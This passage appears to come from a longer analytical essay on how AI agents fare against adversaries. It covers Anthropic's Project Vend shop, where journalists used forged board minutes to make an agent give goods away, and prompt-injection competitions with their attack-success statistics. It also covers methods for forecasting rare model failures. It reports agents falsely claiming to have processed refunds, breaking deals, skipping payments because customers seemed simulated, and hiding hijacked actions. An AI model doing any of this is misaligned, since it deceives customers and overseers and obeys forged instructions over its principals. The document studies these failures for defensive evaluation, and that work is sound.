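Claudius was a poor trader even when nobody was trying to trick it. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

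### What customers obtained by asking

Customers talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

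Each discount cost little, but a shop that gives nearly everyone 25% off has to mark its goods up by a third to break even. The loss on metal cubes was closer to a single blunder. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and metal objects then became popular. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, then bought a lot of cubes to sell at a loss. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

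### Procedures and a chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the shop did much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a web browser, a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which made its quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer but more realistic. Anthropic considers these procedures among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London.

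Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise the shopkeeper as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

| Concession to customers | Change after the chief executive arrived |
| --- | --- |
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, approved about 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and rejected more than 100. The large fall in discounts overstates the improvement, because a discount usually costs the shop only part of the price, while a refund costs all of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and tended to miss many of the same problems, much as KataGo's evaluations of its own games missed its errors.

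It is hard to tell which changes helped, because the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have reduced losses even without stronger defences.

Some customers had moved on to other tricks. One employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. Each ten-cent rise would have cost the shop $40. The contract was also illegal under a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped it only when another employee told them so.

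During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, and the organisers had to take back control.

### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal agreed to try the shop in its newsroom. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, described the next three weeks in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. Claudius began with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

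The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually announced a free-for-all that was meant to last one day. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then accused it of violating a plainly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius responded by cutting every price to zero.

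Around the same time, Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. Within days, nearly all the stock was gone and Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. Slashdot's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic installed a second version with Sonnet 4.5 and a new chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ended the free promotion. For a while, Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a forged document that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash, and after the two discussed the news, Seymour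 Cash accepted it and everything became free again.

Cutting every price to zero was a blunder because that one decision made the shop lose money on every later sale. The $80 limit restricted what Claudius could spend on a purchase, but nothing restricted how far it could cut prices. A step score would barely have reflected the problem. If half of Long's 140 messages were Claudius's replies and it held firm in all but the last, it would have resisted in 69 of 70 replies, or 98.6%. The forged minutes were even more efficient, since they removed the supervisor's authority to refuse anything.

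The journalists also repeated what had worked. They got free goods with three different stories, each of which misled Claudius about what it was or whose orders it had to follow. They worked in a shared channel where they could watch one another's attempts, which made them a strong adversary.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the text it can consider at once, had filled up. Researchers could check this by giving the forged minutes to a freshly started copy. If the copy rejected them, the length of the earlier conversations would be a likely cause. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use, so the trial may exaggerate how easily those versions would give in.

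This anecdotal trial shows that a failure is possible. People using only chat made the shop give everything away, and they did so again after Anthropic had improved it. But one newsroom and one run of each version aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. There was also no identical shop with ordinary customers for comparison, so we don't know how much Claudius would have lost without the attacks.

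### Shops in 2026

A later agent handled a forgery better. In June 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and described a request as officially approved. This is encouraging, but the letter seems to have supported a request for prohibited goods, which Claudius had also refused from the start. A forged reason to lower prices would have been a closer comparison with the newsroom trial.

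Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. When dozens came in at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. A hostile customer could cause the same overload on purpose.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it was becoming boring, and that he doubted humans could now do much better. But his company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, has struggled even without attackers. Luna, a Claude-based agent, manages it with help from human clerks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September report by SFGate, a local news site, that Luna's original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. The reporter found no other customers and little worth buying.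 A shop's losses are therefore poor evidence of exploitation unless someone also records what its customers did.

### Simulated shops

Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version, which lasts for a simulated year. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs, so the score can hide one disastrous run.

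Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017.59, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, beating the previous record of $5,478.16. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average balance of $11,182 in a separate contest between models running competing machines. These models are newer than the ones in the newsroom, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the customers.

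Epoch AI says the simulation includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but it does not mention customers who forge documents, share successful tricks or spend hours wearing the agent down.

Often the agent itself behaved badly. Opus 4.6 falsely told a customer that it had processed a refund. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but performed worse. A higher balance can therefore reflect a greater willingness to cheat customers rather than a greater ability to resist their manipulation.

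Models may also act differently because they detect that the customers aren't real. A slide from an Andon Labs talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

### A controlled market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers better evidence on what happens when an agent bargains with a stronger one. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Employees exchanged real goods based on only one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186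 deals worth just over $4,000.

The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
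| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was $20.05, so the weaker model cost its user about 12–13% on a typical deal. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers did not control which deals took place and Opus may have found better opportunities.

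Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its chance of selling. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that another 2025 study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

Opus was stronger than Haiku, but it wasn't a strong adversary because it was bargaining for its own user, not searching for Haiku's particular weaknesses. An agent trained to exploit Haiku would probably have gained more. Haiku's losses also built up over many ordinary deals, whereas the newsroom shop lost most of its stock through a few disastrous decisions.

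Such losses are easy to miss. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants had seen their results from all four markets when they stated a preference, whereas a person using an agent in a real market would see only one.

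## Prompt injection with repeated attempts

In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions in something an agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a file of code. The attacker never talks to the agent, whereas the journalists who emptied Claudius's shop argued with it directly. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it can mistake instructions in the material for part of the request. An agent asked only to summarise an email might then send out private files or make a payment.

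An attacker can easily try again by sending another email or editing the page, and a failed attempt usually does them no harm. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts the attacker had.

### Counting the tries

The *attack success rate at k* is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this counts scenarios rather than individual attempts. If resisting an attack counts as a success for the agent, the attack success rate at k is 1 − pass^k.

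If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then

attack success rate at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90.

Nguyen and colleagues studied jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden help. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and fairly old model. In the main test, a language-model grader judged that none of the requests had worked. When they sampled 100 replies to each request, the same kind of grader found at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50.

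Some of those 25 may be grading errors, because extra attempts give the grader more chances to be wrong. If a grader mistakes 1% of harmless replies for successful attacks, a model that never fails would appear to fail in 63% of scenarios within 100 attempts. Prompt injection tests are less prone to this problem, since a program can often check whether the agent made the payment or deleted the file.

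### Why 4.7% does not become 99%

Gray Swan, a security company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, against which attacks succeeded as much as 92% of the time.

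The independence formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts, which is close to the observed rate. It also predicts 99% within 100 attempts, but in more than a third of the scenarios all 100 failed. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so the later attempts are mostly in scenarios where they rarely or never work.

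The average success rate per attempt is misleading when an attack works better in some scenarios than in others. Suppose a test has two scenarios, and an attack works 9.4% of the time in one and never in the other. The average is 4.7%, but the success rate can't rise above 50% however many times the attacker tries. In general, if attempts within each scenario are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in more than one attempt is always lower when success rates differ between scenarios than when every scenario has the same average rate.

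Opus 4.5's results fit more than one mixture of scenarios. In mixture A, 63% of scenarios have a 7.5% chance of failing on each attempt, and the rest never fail. In mixture B, 59% have a 7.9% chance and the rest have a 0.1% chance.

| Attempts | Reported | All scenarios equal | Mixture A (invented) | Mixture B (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
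| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 63.0% | 84.9% |

Both mixtures match all three reported figures to within about half a percentage point, yet they differ by 22 points at 1,000 attempts. The average single-attempt rate is compatible with all three right-hand columns, so it isn't enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Even the full set of reported figures doesn't show whether the scenarios that haven't failed yet are safe or would fail with more attempts. Statistical models can extend the curve, but only by assuming something about those scenarios.

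An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed with each attempt, so the overall chance of success can exceed the value given by the independence formula.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models.

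Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent partway through an ordinary job and let the attacker write one piece of what the agent would read next. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, not mention it in its final reply. In 39 scenarios, a program checked for the action. Participants could try as many drafts as they liked before submitting one for judging, and every draft counts as an attempt.

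They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at 8.5% and Opus 4.5 did best at 0.5%. That is about a ninth of the single-attempt rate in Gray Swan's other test, and the same model has several more scores that are just as legitimate:

| What was measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
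| Successful attacks from the competition, on any model, that worked when rerun on Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Single strong attacks that succeeded in the earlier test | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios that somebody broke at least once | 35.1% |
| Scenarios broken within 100 attempts in the earlier test | 63.0% |

The 35.1% figure means attackers broke 13 of 37 scenarios, excluding four from a warm-up round. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario if people spread them evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the independence formula predicts that attackers would break about 80% of the scenarios. Instead, the roughly 60 successes were all in the same 13 scenarios.

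In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) stresses that successful attacks kept coming at a roughly constant rate. This is true of the total, but the total includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it doesn't show that attacks kept succeeding in new scenarios.

Repetition also matters because a successful attack can work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models. An attacker's chances against Opus 4.5 were therefore about one in 200 per draft while searching for an attack, and at least one in two after finding one that worked. The average over all attempts describes the search, so it understates the chances of anyone who reuses or buys a successful attack.

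Attacks also transferred between models, though mostly in one direction. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in how language models learn to follow instructions. They call for defences outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can do after reading untrusted text.

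The competition's setup favored attackers in some ways. They saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off. But attackers got only one turn per attempt, so they could not build on the agent's reply as the journalists did with Claudius. The headline rates are also lower than the rates of harm, because an attack counted only if the agent's reply hid the action. Robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action 1–3% of the time, but often revealed it in the reply.

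Dziemian notes that deployed agents may read thousands of outside inputs a day. The 0.5% success rate is for inputs written by people competing to hijack the agent, and most emails are not attacks. If an agent receives one such attack a day among 2,000 ordinary messages, about one attack would succeed every 200 days. If an attacker sends 100 a day, about one would succeed every two days.

### The setting can matter more than the model

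In the competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that call software tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The order differed for some models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer, nearly twice the rate when it called tools.

The differences were far larger for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. VentureBeat reported the figures from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests. In one constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical environment, with reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Averaging these results would hide the difference between the two environments.

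The zero did not carry over to Opus 4.8, released in May. VentureBeat gives its single-attempt rate in coding as 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards. The test used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model's behaviour. A harder test may explain part of the rise, although Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than Opus 4.7. Either way, a buyer who took the earlier zero to apply to Claude in coding generally would have been wrong within four months.

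Anthropic also had professionals attack the models in 129 web environments, ten times in each. Without safeguards and with reasoning on, 31.5% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded. With safeguards, 0.5% did, which is six or seven of 1,290 attempts. Those successes could all have come from one environment, or 0.8% of the total, or each from a different one, or about 5%. Developers need to publish both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments broken, as Anthropic did, because readers can't calculate either from the other.

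Anthropic's browser and desktop agents include the safeguards, but a company that builds its own agent on Opus 4.8 gets only the model. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them.

### The models of 2026

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks that people wrote for its competitions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses it to compare models at one attempt and at 15. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. The last column applies the independence formula to the single-attempt rate.

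| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction if all scenarios were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than a series of 15 against Opus 5. Among models from outside Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rates for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%.

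The three GPT-5.6 models rank in the opposite order on a different test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their average failure rates on OpenAI's own indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna is therefore the most robust of the three against OpenAI's automated attacker but the least robust against attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, so a single failure rate is not enough to choose between the models.

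OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a large improvement. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card had put Sol at 20.0%, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Because both companies tested Sol, a rough comparison is still possible. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's and Opus 5's was a tenth, which suggests that Opus 5 remained harder to hijack than Astra.

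Anthropic released two models newer than Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 2.8% and 2.6% within 15 attempts, slightly worse than Opus 5. A newer or more capable model is not necessarily more robust, so these results don't show how robust the 5.2 models are.

### Has the weakness nearly closed?

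The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the optimistic case. With the safeguards of Anthropic's own products switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to beat both as well as the model. Without these safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and only 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Two months earlier, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 31.5%. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who found this more exciting than any of Opus 5's other scores and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

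These are big improvements, and they make attacks much harder for anyone who relies on known tricks. It is unclear whether they help as much against attackers who develop new ones.

Gray Swan's benchmark draws its "fifteen attempts" from a fixed collection of existing attacks, which can't change in response to what the model does. The 1,810 attacks used on Astra came from competitions held no later than April 2026, months before Astra's release, so their writers were working against older models. In the first competition, attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones, and these attacks made up most of the collection that Dziemian and colleagues reran. Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of that collection, largely because of attacks that had never been a threat to it. The attacks that had beaten it before still succeeded at least half the time.

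Published defences have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues retested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite the study as showing that such attacks easily get past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. The study also included a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences for prizes of up to $8,000. The contestants faced a stricter standard than the automated attacks, because the agent had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. Tseng and colleagues found the same thing in Go, where a repaired KataGo never lost to the old adversary but soon lost to a retrained one.

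Developers can also automate the search for new attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its other models before they are widely released. OpenAI reports that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections, and that its latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be very informative.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train its newer models, much as Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against successive adversaries. The share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks that the models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell by a factor of 18. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three. The two measures aren't the same, but unequal numbers of attempts can't easily explain so wide a gap. A more natural explanation is that Astra learned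 most about the kind of attacker it had trained against. Astra still improved against both that attacker and a different one, which some of the repaired Go programs did not.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, welcomed Opus 5's results but wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. One of his readers objected that the paper he relied on is about jailbreaks, and that a model built to keep instructions separate from other text might avoid the problem. The objection seems fair. Even a sound impossibility result would be of little use for estimating how much work an attacker has to do, which is what has changed.

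On present evidence, recent models with good safeguards block most of the attacks that were public when their developers tested them. It is much less certain how they would fare against an attacker who spends weeks on one product. Such an attacker would make more than 15 attempts and would not spread them evenly over the scenarios. A 2.0% failure rate within 15 attempts is an average over scenarios, and if it comes from a few that fail often, the attacker will target those.

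Real products can also make the search harder than the tests do. The competition showed attackers the agent's response to every draft, but someone who emails a stranger's agent may never learn what it did. Companies can also notice a burst of suspicious messages and block the sender. Even so, VentureBeat reported that soon after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor used a planted file to make it send out a user's confidential documents. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, the model that had come first in the public competition.

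Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition through August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer three-week contest with large prizes for hijacking production agents, meaning the model and the software around it in use. Contestants can adapt their attacks to both the model and the safeguards, whereas the attacks in a fixed benchmark cannot adapt.

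## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Most developers can't hold a public contest for every product, so they usually have to estimate how often rare failures will happen from a test with far fewer queries than the product will receive. The test may contain a thousand queries, while the most popular models answer billions a day.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails on each query with probability p, and the failures are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

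(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. This is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

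A tester who sees no failures in a thousand queries therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. The tester would need about three million queries without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and invited the public to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model and about 15 lines of security instructions. In June, Willison (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody had obtained the secret in a final total of 6,000 attempts.

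The rule gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05%. However, the attempts were not independent. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes one person sending 20 variations in four minutes. Counting the 2,000 people instead of their emails raises the bound to 0.15%. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked repetitive, and a skipped email tests very little. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably facing a coordinated security exercise, so later attackers faced an agent that already expected attacks.

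Even with 6,000 independent attempts, the bound would apply only to emails like the ones people sent. Most were single attempts, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers' success rate against Opus 4.5, a similar but older model, was ten times the bound.

The bound also applies to an average over emails, and one email could be far more effective than the rest. If one in every 10,000 emails that people might write worked every time, a random batch of 6,000 would miss all such emails 55% of the time. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

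### Counting near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Counting failures wastes information because it treats a query that never gets a harmful answer the same as one that gets a harmful answer once in 5,000 replies.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

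As in the jailbreak tests by Nguyen and colleagues, some of these may be grading errors that built up over the extra samples.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which needs fewer. They adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is a thousand times less likely under the original. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

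### Extending the line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict the worst query in a much larger set. They start by estimating each test query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. The researchers take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

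ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many different distributions, the distribution of the highest value in a sample approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line far enough into the tail.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the point where only one query in n scores higher. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

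ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

They then convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The first two rows of the invented example below come from a test of 1,000 queries. For simplicity, the line passes through only two points.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
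| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models and the two base models behind them, using 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

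The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores, so its forecasts for extreme queries depend largely on ordinary ones.

| Method | Average error | Forecasts that were too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line through the ten highest scores | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 34% |
| Log-normal fit to all scores | 2.4 orders of magnitude | 72% |

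The line did better and was less likely to give false reassurance. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of this size were small in absolute terms.

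These experiments mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

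A deployment can also be risky even if no single query is likely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

### When the test lacks the worst kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment and that the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test, the line reflects only the other kinds, and the forecast may be far too low.

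They tested the method on prompts from real conversations that had been marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models in the study. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They also built a case in which the second assumption usually fails. A model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contain text that a program optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks more than quadrupled the squared error. A test of ordinary Go games would have had the same gap, because large loops in danger of capture almost never appear in them.

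Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a larger deployment, forecast failures in the deployment from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They also block changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest chance of a leak. But the training requires examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't prepare the model for attacks nobody has thought of.

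### Many attempts at the same request

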